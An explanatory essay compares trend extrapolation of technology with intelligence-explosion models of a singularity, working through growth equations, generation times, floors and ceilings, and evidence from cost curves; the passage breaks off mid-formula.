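# Accelerating technological change: a continuing trend or a discrete singularity?

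## Two claims about accelerating change

Accelerating change is the observation that technology changes faster now than it did in the past. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2007 that change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and was faster 500 years ago than 5,000 years ago. According to a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong, there were more technological revolutions in the last 200 years than in the 20,000 years before them. That comparison depends on what counts as a revolution, but both sides of the dispute accept that change has sped up over the long run.

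Writers on accelerating technological change disagree about what follows from it. On the trend reading, technology moves along regular curves that can be extended to predict what is coming. On the loop reading, machines will at some point take over the work of improving machines, and progress will then depart from the earlier curves. People often hold both views at once, and both are popularly called "the singularity", which has made them hard to tell apart.

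### The trend reading and the loop reading

The trend reading runs like this:

1. Each technology helps people to build the next one, so change speeds up.
2. Measures of technology, such as the price or speed of computing, follow smooth curves as a result, and the curves are usually exponential.
3. The curves will keep their shape for decades to come.
4. Therefore one can work out roughly when a given capability will arrive, human-level AI included.

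The argument depends mostly on step 3. A curve can be smooth for a century and then flatten, so anyone extrapolating the trend needs a reason to expect it to continue. The inventor Ray Kurzweil offers one, which he calls the law of accelerating returns.

The loop reading starts from the source of technology:

1. All technology so far has come from human brains, which have stayed much the same throughout.
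2. At some point technology will produce minds that are better at research than the best humans.
3. Those minds will design better minds in turn, and each round will yield enough to keep the process going.
4. Therefore, from that point on, progress will run faster than any curve fitted to the earlier period would imply.

This is in essence an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965 under the name "intelligence explosion".

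Both arguments involve feedback. In the trend reading, it has been running since the first tools, with the human brain as a fixed part of the process. In the loop reading, engineers become able to improve that part, which is why supporters expect a break. The trend reading describes a pattern, and one can accept it without knowing why the pattern exists. The loop reading includes a cause and a condition that must be met before the change begins, so smooth curves before then are only weak evidence against it.

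The condition can also be met gradually. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" for any case in which AI contributes to building better AI, even if humans still do almost all of the work or the gains quickly fizzle out. By that definition the process has already begun, since Ord lists AI systems that found better training algorithms and helped write the code for new AI systems. The loop reading also requires step 3, the claim that each round yields enough to sustain the next.

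Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. It forecasts that AI will probably take over the software work first and chip production last. The software loop also has the shortest time lags, since each round requires training a new model, while the chip production loop has the longest, since each round requires building new factories. So even if the loop reading is right about software, the other two loops could take years longer to close.

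### Where the word "singularity" comes from

The word "singularity" entered the subject through Ulam's (1958) obituary, *John von Neumann*. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about how the ever faster progress of technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. This is a single sentence in a long memoir, and Ulam did not elaborate. It directly follows von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science, and it does not mention intelligent machines.

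Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" its modern use. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) traces this use to an opinion article Vinge published in 1983 and credits a later essay with spreading it. In that essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used the word for a change caused by the creation of minds more intelligent than humans. He remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and without it he foresaw only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb.

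Vinge called the event a singularity because it limited prediction. Past that point, people would have to discard their existing models of the world. He thought science-fiction writers had met the problem first. The more carefully they extrapolated, the more they felt "an opaque wall across the future". In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained the word with two analogies. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, and Vinge added that nothing need become infinite there. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly. He wrote that what lies beyond is less knowable than what came before, which is a milder claim than saying it is unknowable.

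Vinge's forecast combines the two readings. In 1993 he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he based those dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also expected that trends would stop being useful for prediction once it arrived. These views are consistent as long as one doesn't extrapolate past that point.

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) identified at least nine meanings of the word "singularity". One is progress becoming infinite in a finite time. Another is the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, when change stops speeding up and starts to slow down. Sandberg also found writers confused over whether they meant an event or the whole historical trend. AI alignment researchers have since largely dropped the term, according to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles.

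### Yudkowsky's three schools

Yudkowsky sorted the main uses of the word "singularity" into three schools of thought. He separated each school's core claim, which is fairly modest, from a strong claim that goes well beyond it.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up. People expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lives, and so expect too little. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies with fair precision. | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
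| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past. | To know what a superhuman mind would do, one would have to be as smart as it is. The future after its creation is therefore absolutely unpredictable. | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than humans could make themselves smarter still, which creates a positive feedback. | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Intelligence surges far past the human level before it meets physical limits. | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky himself |

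The trend reading is the first school's strong claim. The loop reading belongs to the third school but is weaker than that school's strong claim. It requires progress to depart from its earlier curve, but not necessarily to reach the limits of physics.

The event horizon is a claim about knowledge, so growth figures cannot test it. Its strong form also looks overstated. The illustration is the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves one could predict only by playing at its level. But a weak player can still predict with some confidence that Deep Blue will win.

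In Yudkowsky's view, the three core claims support one another. If change feeds on itself, smarter-than-human minds arrive sooner than people expect. Such minds could improve themselves, and a world that contained them would be very strange. But he argued that the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is Moore's law, the observation that the capacity of computer chips doubles about every two years. Suppose a forecaster expects smarter-than-human AI this century and also extends Moore's law to predict what computers will be like in 2099. The forecast contradicts the strong event horizon, because it predicts a world that superhuman minds have shaped. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion, because the two-year doubling comes from a period in which human engineers designed the chips at the speed of human thought. Once the designers run on transistors, there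 is no reason for the same amount of design work to take two years.

The event horizon and the intelligence explosion also conflict, though Yudkowsky did not spell this out. The claim that intelligence will surge until it meets physical limits is a prediction about the time after superhuman minds exist, and the strong event horizon rules out all such predictions.

Someone who favors the trend reading could reply to the Moore's law example that the curve may already bend upward, and that machine designers will keep it on course when human designers no longer can. But if any speed-up can be counted as part of the curve, the trend and loop readings lead to the same predictions. To distinguish the two, someone who favors the trend reading has to specify the shape of the curve in advance.

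### Exponential and superexponential growth

The usual candidate for that shape is exponential growth, in which the percentage rate is constant and each doubling takes the same time. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

The table compares three ways a quantity could grow if its first doubling takes two years. In the first, every doubling takes two years. In the second, the first four doublings take two years, one year, two-thirds of a year and half a year, and later doublings keep getting shorter by less each time. In the third, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. For each case, the table shows how many years the quantity takes to reach a given multiple of its starting value.

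| Multiple of the start | Constant doubling time | Doubling time shrinks slowly (2, 1, ⅔, ½ ...) | Doubling time halves (2, 1, ½, ¼ ...) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 8 | 4.2 | 3.75 |
| about 1,000 | 20 | 5.9 | just under 4 |
| about 1 million | 40 | 7.2 | just under 4 |

The first case is exponential and the other two are superexponential. When the doubling time halves with each doubling, infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so the quantity passes every finite level within that time. This is called singular growth. Chalmers quotes a version that Yudkowsky proposed in 1996: computing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' work, and once the designers are computers, each doubling halves the calendar time that the next two years of work will take. When the doubling time shrinks slowly, the quantity also ends up above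 any exponential, but it is finite at every date. Ord thinks this middle class is neglected because the equations that economists usually apply to AI allow exponential and singular growth but nothing in between.

So "accelerating" is ambiguous. Thorstad points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that growth rates normally measure relative change, so going from 1 to 2 is the same growth as going from 2 to 4. By that measure, exponential growth is constant, and it accelerates only if one counts the number of units gained each year. He adds that exponential growth is often too slow to be called an explosion, since at 2 percent a year a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. The observation that change is faster now than 500 years ago fits either kind of curve.

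### Three meanings of "discrete"

"Discrete singularity" can mean an infinite value in an equation, a sudden change in the growth rate, or an identifiable event that causes growth to change. Any one of these can occur without the others.

The mathematical singularity is the date at which a modelled quantity has no finite value. Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite, and Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models does. These researchers expect the model to stop fitting at some earlier date, much as an exponential model of a population stops fitting when food runs short. Sandberg complains that some critics dismiss the whole topic as unphysical because they take the infinity literally. He quotes Johansen and Sornette, who treat such infinities as signs of an "abrupt change of regime" to come. The modelled curve has no abrupt change in slope on its way to infinity,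 because the same rule applies throughout. Singular growth can therefore be the smooth continuation of a trend up to the point where the model fails.

A sudden change in the rate of growth is different. A quantity might grow at one rate for centuries and then, within a short time, settle at a much higher one. It would remain finite throughout. One could detect the change from the figures without knowing its cause.

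An identifiable event, such as the first AI system that can do AI research without human help, might not show up in the figures when it happens. AISafety.info notes that the transition to superintelligence could be continuous and eventually become very fast. It cites Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who predicts a "slow takeoff" but still thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely. People may also disagree about when the event began and ended. Vinge thought this could happen in a soft takeoff, which would take years, unlike a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours.

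An event can look like a break even when no growth rate has changed. Sandberg describes a simple model, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low level while human intelligence stays constant. People are poor at telling apart degrees of intelligence far below their own, so they see little progress for a long time. When machine intelligence then passes through the narrow human range and keeps rising, they perceive a sudden leap.

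The loop reading requires that the causal event occur and that growth change as a result, but it does not require growth to become infinite. This is close to what Chalmers calls the core sense of "singularity", an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not any quantity diverges. A trend reader can accept the event as one more point on the curve, and can even accept an equation with an infinity in it, but must deny that the event changes the course of growth.

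Whether there has been such a change also depends on what one measures. Thorstad requires any singularity hypothesis to name a quantity and claim that it will accelerate and cause a discontinuity in human history. He examines the general intelligence of artificial agents, whereas writers who see a continuing trend more often plot the price of computing, and economists plot world output. The research ability of AI systems could jump while chip prices fell at their usual rate, and the jump might not show up in world output for years.

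## Which feedback equations reach a singularity

Both readings start from the premise that technology helps people make more technology, but that premise doesn't determine the shape of the curve. Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, argues that more efficient technologies and institutions free time and energy for research and make new ideas easier to test and spread. He extrapolates the process as hyperbolic growth, in which a quantity equals a constant divided by a power of the time left before some date, and gets a singularity around 2040. He interprets the infinity as a transition to a new form of society, which he calls the global brain. Kurzweil describes much the same feedback but gets a curve that is finite at every date. Neither calculation includes a point at which machines take over research.

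So the same verbal argument supports equations with and without a singularity. The equations differ in how strongly the speed of progress depends on the current level of technology.

### The growth exponent

Economists usually write that response as a power:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The growth exponent p measures the strength of the feedback. When p is 0, there is no feedback and technology rises at a constant speed. When p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and when p is 2, doubling A quadruples it. Any p above 0 gives feedback, but only some of these values lead to a singularity.

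Whether a feedback equation reaches a singularity depends on how its doubling times change. Technology has to rise twice as far to get from 2A to 4A as from A to 2A, but at each level it rises 2^p times as fast as it did at half that level. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2^p, or 2^(1−p), times as long as the one before. The table shows how many years growth takes for three values of p, if the first doubling takes one year.

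| Multiple of the start | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 6.7 | 5 | 3.9 |
| about 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 5.8 |
| about 1 million | 101 | 20 | 7.2 |
| about 1 billion | 424 | 30 | 7.6 |
| infinity | never | never | 7.7 |

With p at 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. Technology still gains more units each year than the year before, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. With p at 1, every doubling takes a year and growth is exponential. With p at 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, so if the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings take a total of about 7.7 years (1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + ...).

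Any exponent above 1 produces a singularity in finite time. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), writes the exponent as (n + 1)/n and finds that the singularity then comes at time n. The closer the exponent is to 1, the later the singularity comes. In general the wait is 1/((p − 1)g), where p is the exponent and g is the current growth rate. If technology is growing at 10 percent a year, an exponent of 2 puts the singularity 10 years away, 1.2 puts it 50 years away, and 1.02 puts it 500 years away. The 500-year figure has little practical meaning, since hardly anyone would trust such an equation for that long.

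Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, used the same kind of equation to model the loop reading directly. While humans do the engineering, AI improves exponentially because the engineers' ability stays constant. Once AI is as capable as its engineers, it replaces them, and the exponent rises from 1 to 2. Kendiukhov measured AI by processor performance, doubling every 18 months, and assumed for illustration that the human brain was 100 times ahead. Under these assumptions, AI catches up in about ten years, and the singularity follows a little over two years later. If the exponent rose only to 1.2, the singularity would come almost 11 years after AI caught up.

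The dates mean little because the estimates Kendiukhov cites for the brain's computing power differ by more than eleven orders of magnitude, and processor speed is a poor proxy for engineering ability. The useful part of the model is the change in p, which is one way to make the loop reading precise. This change also complicates forecasting the date, because human engineers produce the same exponential growth whatever the exponent is after the handover.

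Growth can shift gradually from exponential to singular. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) supposed that humans go on working at a steady pace while computers contribute to research in proportion to their speed, V. In suitable units, his model is dV/dt = V + V². When computers are slow, the V term dominates and speed rises exponentially. When they are fast, the V² term dominates and growth is singular. If humans working alone would double computer speed every two years, speed is less than 1 percent above the old exponential trend fourteen years before the singularity, some 60 percent above it about three years before, and roughly ten times as high three and a half months before. The equation stays the same throughout, and computers match the human contribution only two years before the singularity.

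Moravec thought this model was too optimistic because it assumes that each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, whereas new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He tried several weaker assumptions. The equations still reached a singularity until he made computer speed proportional to knowledge, which produced exponential growth instead.

Feedbacks that are each too weak to produce a singularity can also produce one together. Sandberg reviews an economic model in which research draws on both existing knowledge and capital, with an exponent for each. If the exponents sum to more than 1, the model reaches a singularity even with a fixed population, and even if each exponent is below 1. Someone who measures only the effect of existing knowledge on research could therefore underestimate p.

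Some economists rule out a singularity by assumption. Sandberg describes two requirements they have placed on models of knowledge, that knowledge never becomes infinite at a finite date and that it was never zero at a finite date in the past. With a fixed power law, only p = 1, which gives exponential growth, satisfies both. Sandberg objects that a model need not hold for all time, so the requirements give no reason to expect exponential growth now.

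### Between exponential and singular growth

In the power-law family, growth becomes singular as soon as p exceeds 1. Ord asked whether that is true of feedback in general or only of powers. He replaced kA^p with an arbitrary function, f(A), and worked out how long technology would take to reach infinity. If A rises at speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the date of the singularity:

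t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

As long as f(A) stays positive, growth reaches a singularity exactly when this integral is finite. For a power law, the integral is finite when p is above 1, which agrees with the table.

If dA/dt = A log A, the relative growth rate is log A, which rises with A, so growth is superexponential. But A does not reach infinity in finite time, because the time it takes to grow is given by the integral of 1/(A log A), which is log(log A) and increases without bound, though extremely slowly. The solution is A(t) = A₀^(e^t). This is double exponential growth, in which the logarithm of A grows exponentially.

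Double exponential growth sounds milder than growth towards a singularity, but over any range that matters it can be faster. Suppose A starts at 2 and the equation is scaled so that the first doubling again takes a year. Then 10 doublings take 3.5 years and 30 take 5 years, compared with 5.8 and 7.6 years when p is 1.2. The p = 1.2 curve has to overtake eventually, because it reaches infinity after 7.7 years. It does so in the last ten-thousandth of a second. (A different starting value would change these figures, since the effect of a logarithm depends on the units of A.)

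Kurzweil preferred double exponential growth. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he derived it in two ways. The first assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, which gives ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then added that the resources people devote to computing also grow exponentially, which makes the growth rate itself rise exponentially. The second uses network effects. Kurzweil reasoned that a network of n users is worth about log n to each user, and so n log n in total. By analogy, he wrote dW/dt = W + W log W.

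The first derivation assumes that resources grow on a fixed schedule, which Sandberg identified as a weak point. If better technology makes the economy richer, and some of the extra wealth goes into computing, then resources also depend on W and the equation again produces a singularity. Moravec had worked through a similar case in 1999. He let both the power of each computer and the number of computers rise in proportion to knowledge, so total computing power rose as the square of knowledge, and his equation reached infinity. The choice between the two equations therefore depends partly on an economic question, whether investment in computing responds to progress in computing or grows independently.

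Kurzweil gave two reasons for rejecting exponents above 1: the historical data fit a double exponential, and infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. The second reason is weak because double exponential growth would also exceed physical limits, and in the example above it would exceed them sooner.

Ord thinks an equation like A log A is plausible when the two factors have different causes. Let A be the number of AI researchers, and suppose that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A because they pick up a few ideas from one another. Their total contribution is then A log A. But if later ideas are even slightly harder to find, this might become A^0.99 log A, which eventually grows more slowly than an exponential. Slightly increasing returns would instead produce a singularity. Ord, like Moravec before him, also found a series of equations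 that give faster growth without a singularity. Multiplying A log A by log(log A) gives a triple exponential, another logarithm gives a quadruple one, and so on. Raising the last factor to any power above 1 produces a singularity. Continuous equations therefore give superexponential growth without a singularity only within a very narrow range.

### Infinities that come from the choice of measure

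Some singularities are harmless because they arise from the way people measure progress. Ord's example is mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of reliability. If a system fails on 10 percent of its tasks and its failure rate falls by 2 percentage points a year, it completes an average of 10 tasks per failure at first, then 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50 over the next four years. In the fifth year the number becomes infinite. These figures follow the equation dA/dt = kA^p exactly, with p equal to 2. Over the same period the success rate rises in a straight line from 90 to 100 percent, which is physically possible.

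Physicists call this a coordinate singularity. The equations Karl Schwarzschild published for a black hole in 1916 contain an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it comes from the choice of coordinates. The infinity at the center of the black hole remains in any coordinates. Ord warns that the time horizon, a popular measure of how long a task an AI system can complete, behaves somewhat like mean time between failures. It could become infinite for a system that is perfectly reliable at a narrow range of tasks but lacks other abilities.

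Whether AI progress is exponential or superexponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure, based on the odds of winning, and the same improvement is exponential on that measure. Nothing about chess makes one scale the right one, and the choice is even less clear for a general measure of intelligence.

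Whether growth is singular depends much less on the scale. If a quantity grows without limit by a certain date, so do its logarithm, its square and its square root. Squaring a measure or taking its square root changes the exponent p but keeps it on the same side of 1. For instance, squaring a measure with p = 1.2 gives p = 1.1, and taking its square root gives p = 1.4. The scale does matter when an unlimited measure is converted to a limited one, such as mean time between failures to the success rate.

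Many recent models of AI efficiency let A stand for the amount of AI labor that a given stock of computers can supply, which avoids having to measure intelligence. Ord points out that such a model describes an explosion of labor, and that unlimited labor of one kind need not bring unlimited ability. Much recent AI progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. On tasks without a reliable check, a system could stop improving however much computing power it had.

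### Generation time

The continuous equations assume that every gain speeds up research immediately, but an improved AI system can contribute only after someone has built it. Ord calls the time for one pass around the feedback loop the generation time, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He compares the loop to audio feedback between a microphone and its speaker. If they are 30 meters apart, the volume climbs in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound needs to cross the gap. A continuous equation describes such short steps well enough, but in AI research the steps can last months or years.

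Suppose each round takes a year and adds A² to A, starting from 2. In four years A goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The number of digits roughly doubles every year, so growth is faster than exponential. But A is still finite after any finite number of years, because each round adds a finite amount. The continuous equation dA/dt = A², with the same starting value, reaches infinity after six months, before the first round ends.

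So a singularity is impossible if the generation time is fixed, however much each round adds. It is also impossible if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. Doubling time can mislead because it can shrink towards zero without a singularity. In the example, it does so because each one-year round contains more doublings than the last.

For growth to be singular, the rounds have to speed up. Ord proves that growth in discrete rounds has a singularity if and only if it meets two conditions:

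1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit in before some date.
2. Capability grows without bound over those rounds.

The first condition is much harder to meet than the second. Rounds can shrink towards zero and still take infinitely long in total, as they would if they lasted 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on. But if each round lasts half as long as the one before, the total is only twice the length of the first. The second condition can be met even if capability rises by the same amount every round, or by amounts that shrink slowly enough.

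Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Ord compares two extreme cases. In the first, each round multiplies A by 2^A and the nth round lasts 1/n of a year, which produces no singularity. In the second, the nth round adds only 1/n to A but lasts 1/n^1.01 of a year. That small difference in timing is enough to produce a singularity after about 100 years. But a year and a half before the singularity, A has risen by only about 415 units, and the rounds are already shorter than any physical process could be.

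In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, one of the earliest AI researchers, modeled how research could speed itself up. He assumed that computing power per dollar doubled every four years, and that the rate of improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once machines could do the work of a computer scientist, money spent on computers would enlarge the research community. When artificial research capacity equaled human capacity, the doubling time would fall from four years to two. Because the larger community would make computers cheaper, it would then grow faster.

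The time to infinity in Solomonoff's model depends on spending. It is about 4½ years if a year's budget could buy computing capacity equal to the whole human community at the starting price, about 11 years with a tenth of that budget, and about 21½ with a hundredth. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 therefore makes the time only about five times as long. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his equations would break down, and expected growth of at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper. In the past this had required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted to having "only a faith based on performance of the past" in technologies not yet discovered.

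Ord reduces the model to the same arithmetic as Yudkowsky's version, in which successive doublings of computing speed take two years, one year, half a year and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This corresponds to p = 2. The model meets both of Ord's conditions, so its singularity does not come from using continuous equations.

Moravec's work shows how much of this speed-up the argument needs. In Ord's restatement, this depends on how much faster the nth generation of machines is than the first. If it is n² times as fast, the rounds last 2, 1/2, 2/9 years and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the rounds last 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 years and so on, and their total has no limit. The threshold is growth slightly faster than n, roughly n multiplied by log(n), log(log n) and further iterated logarithms. Computing speed therefore doesn't have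 to improve exponentially from one generation to the next for a singularity to occur, but the whole of each round has to speed up along with the computers.

### Floors, ceilings and the phases of an explosion

That last requirement looks like the least realistic part of the model. In Ord's examples of feedback loops, designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades, and improving a model's main training run takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around it, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds. The shortest loops cover only a small part of what makes a better AI researcher, so they probably run out of improvements quickly unless the model itself gets better. The longer loops include work that faster thinking can shorten only so far. Ord concludes that generation times almost certainly have a floor.

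A floor on the length of each round prevents a singularity but still allows growth to speed up greatly. Suppose a new generation of chips takes two years to design at human speed and three months to manufacture. Each generation doubles the speed of the machines that do the designing, but manufacture still takes three months. The rounds then last 27, 15, 9, 6 and 4½ months, and approach three months. Growth therefore settles at four doublings a year, whereas it would reach a singularity after four years if manufacture took no time. After ten years, computing speed has doubled 24 times, to about 17 million times its starting value. Had it kept doubling every 27 months, it would have grown about 22-fold.

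The size of the change depends on how much of each round can speed up. If manufacture took two years instead of three months, rounds would take four years at first and could never take less than two. The growth rate would at most double, and the change might be hard to see in noisy data. Even a real feedback loop in which machines do all of the design work can therefore produce little break in the trend.

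Capability itself may also have a ceiling, and Ord lists several possible ones. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and could not predict chaotic systems. Current types of chip, or neural networks in general, may fall far short of what physics allows. Training data may lack the information that some skills require. Growth could also stall because systems become too large and complex to improve, long before they are optimal. Ord therefore criticizes the habit of assuming that an intelligence explosion would end only near omniscience. Over very long periods, the speed of light also limits resources. Sandberg shows that the volume of space within reach grows only as the cube of time, so no process that depends on the resources in that volume can stay exponential forever.

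One can add a ceiling to an equation by subtracting a term that is negligible at first but eventually cancels the growth. For instance, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K starts out as exponential growth and levels off at A = K. A hyperbolic equation can be modified in the same way, and the original equation will still fit well until A approaches the ceiling. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, the original equation may be accurate for nearly all of the rise and fail only near the end.

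Floors and ceilings together lead Ord to expect an intelligence explosion to pass through several phases:

- Humans do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- AI does more and more of the research, generation times fall, and growth becomes superexponential.
- Generation times reach their floor. If each round still multiplies capability by a constant factor, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
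- Capability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

The order of the phases depends on the assumptions. If each round added a constant amount instead, growth in the fast phase would be linear. If the ceiling were low, capability might level off before generation times reached their floor, and the fast exponential would never appear. The superexponential phase would fit a simple hyperbolic curve only part of the way, because the growth rate has to stop rising as it nears its new value.

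On this account, a feedback loop can break the earlier trend without any quantity becoming infinite. In the example where manufacture takes three months, the final growth rate is nine times the original, and extending the old exponential for ten years would give a forecast that is too low by a factor of more than 700,000. Ord adds that even a tenfold speed-up of research, with no change in the shape of the curve, would produce a decade of human-only progress each year.

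## The argument for a trend: technology curves and lists of milestones

The equations show what each kind of feedback would do, but not which kind the world has. To settle that, supporters of the trend view use price and performance records kept at the time and lists of milestones compiled by later writers. The records are much better evidence, though they cover a far shorter period.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

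People were extrapolating technology trends long before Kurzweil. According to Kevin Kelly's article *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* on The Technium, the US Air Force was among the first to do it systematically, in the early 1950s. New planes took decades to design and deliver, so the generals wanted to know what technology to expect by the time they were ready.

Kurzweil added a reason for the curves to continue. He set it out in an essay, *the Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), and the argument runs roughly as follows:

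1. People use the best methods from one stage of technology to create the next, so progress speeds up.
2. The returns, such as the computing power that a dollar buys, therefore grow exponentially.
3. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in improving it, and the growth rate itself rises.
4. Any particular method follows an S-curve. It improves slowly, then quickly, and levels off when its potential runs out.
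5. Another method then takes over and starts an S-curve of its own. Together, the S-curves form an envelope that keeps rising.

Kurzweil's main example is computing. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century by how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The machines used five successive methods: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits, but the improvement began long before them. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time of the essay.

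Steps 1 and 3 are both feedback loops, but neither has a threshold at which it switches on. Better tools and larger budgets have helped engineers at every stage. In the double exponential that Kurzweil fitted to his machines, for example, the doubling time falls smoothly from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000, 8 months in 2050 and 4 months in 2100. It does not drop suddenly around 2023, when he expected $1,000 to buy as much computing power as a human brain has.

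Kurzweil wrote that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture," that growth rates stay finite, and that the singularity would look like a break only to people who could not keep up. But he also wrote that a computer with human-level intelligence would necessarily soar past it, and he imagined a thousand scientists who each thought a thousand times faster than people do today. This describes a feedback loop, and his formula has no term for it. Yudkowsky's objection to extending Moore's law past smarter-than-human AI, made in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore also applies to Kurzweil's curve.

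The weakest part of the argument is step 5. An envelope of S-curves keeps rising only if a successor is ready when the old method reaches its limit. Kurzweil counted at least four such replacements in computing, which is a small sample from an unusually successful technology. Travel also went through a series of faster methods. Heylighen notes that Magellan's ships needed more than two years to sail around the world, Jules Verne's fictional traveler took 80 days, a plane in 1945 could do it in two weeks, and a supersonic plane needs less than a day. But airlines retired Concorde, the last supersonic airliner, in 2003. Passengers have flown more slowly since then because too few people would pay for faster aircraft, even though such aircraft were physically possible.

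In response to worries about limits, Kurzweil argued that an evolutionary process does not run out of resources the way rabbits run out of grass, because each stage supplies better tools for the next and a changing environment supplies new options. He accepted that matter and energy set a final limit on computing, but did not expect technology to approach it this century. His argument gives more reason to think that better methods exist than that engineers will find them on schedule.

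### How well price trends extrapolate

Researchers have tested two rules for how costs fall. In the general form of Moore's law, the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage every year. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for airplanes in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production doubles. Progress depends only on time under Moore's law, but under Wright's law it depends on cumulative production, which is a rough measure of effort.

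Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared these and four other rules using data on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of records. They took a date in the past, fitted each rule to the data before it, and checked the forecast against what happened next. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. The gaps between the rules were small, and differences in how predictable the technologies were mattered about ten times as much.

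Many of the technologies in these datasets are chemicals, and their costs also fell roughly exponentially, though more slowly than those of digital technologies. In a closely related dataset, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39 percent a year and the cost of Japanese beer by about 3 percent. These results contradict the popular idea that only digital technologies improve exponentially. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* quotes a passage from the book *The Second Machine Age* that attributes the slow progress of batteries to their being chemical rather than digital.

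Moore's and Wright's laws forecast costs almost equally well because production has usually grown exponentially too. If cost falls by a constant percentage every year, and cumulative production doubles every few years, then cost also falls by a constant percentage with every doubling of production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when one law's forecast is too high or too low, the other's is usually off in the same direction by a similar amount.

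The two laws give different predictions only when the growth rate of production changes. For several decades, the price of solar panels fell by roughly 10 percent a year while cumulative production doubled about every three years, so each doubling cut the price by about 27 percent. Suppose production then started to double every year and a half. Under Moore's law, the price would keep falling by 10 percent a year and would be at 35 percent of its starting level after ten years. Under Wright's law, it would fall by 19 percent a year and end at 12 percent. Nagy and colleagues could not test this difference because their data contained too few cases in which production departed from exponential growth.

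In the dispute over AI, the loop reading predicts that research effort will suddenly grow much faster once machines supply it. If progress depends on effort, as Wright's law suggests, the curve of progress over time would then bend upward even though the relation between effort and progress had not changed. The past reliability of Moore's law is little evidence against such a bend, because the inputs were growing steadily while people were testing it.

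Forecast errors also grow with distance. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a downward drift. Each year the cost falls by its usual percentage, plus or minus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. If a forecaster estimates the drift from m years of changes, the average squared error τ years ahead is proportional to:

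τ + τ²/m

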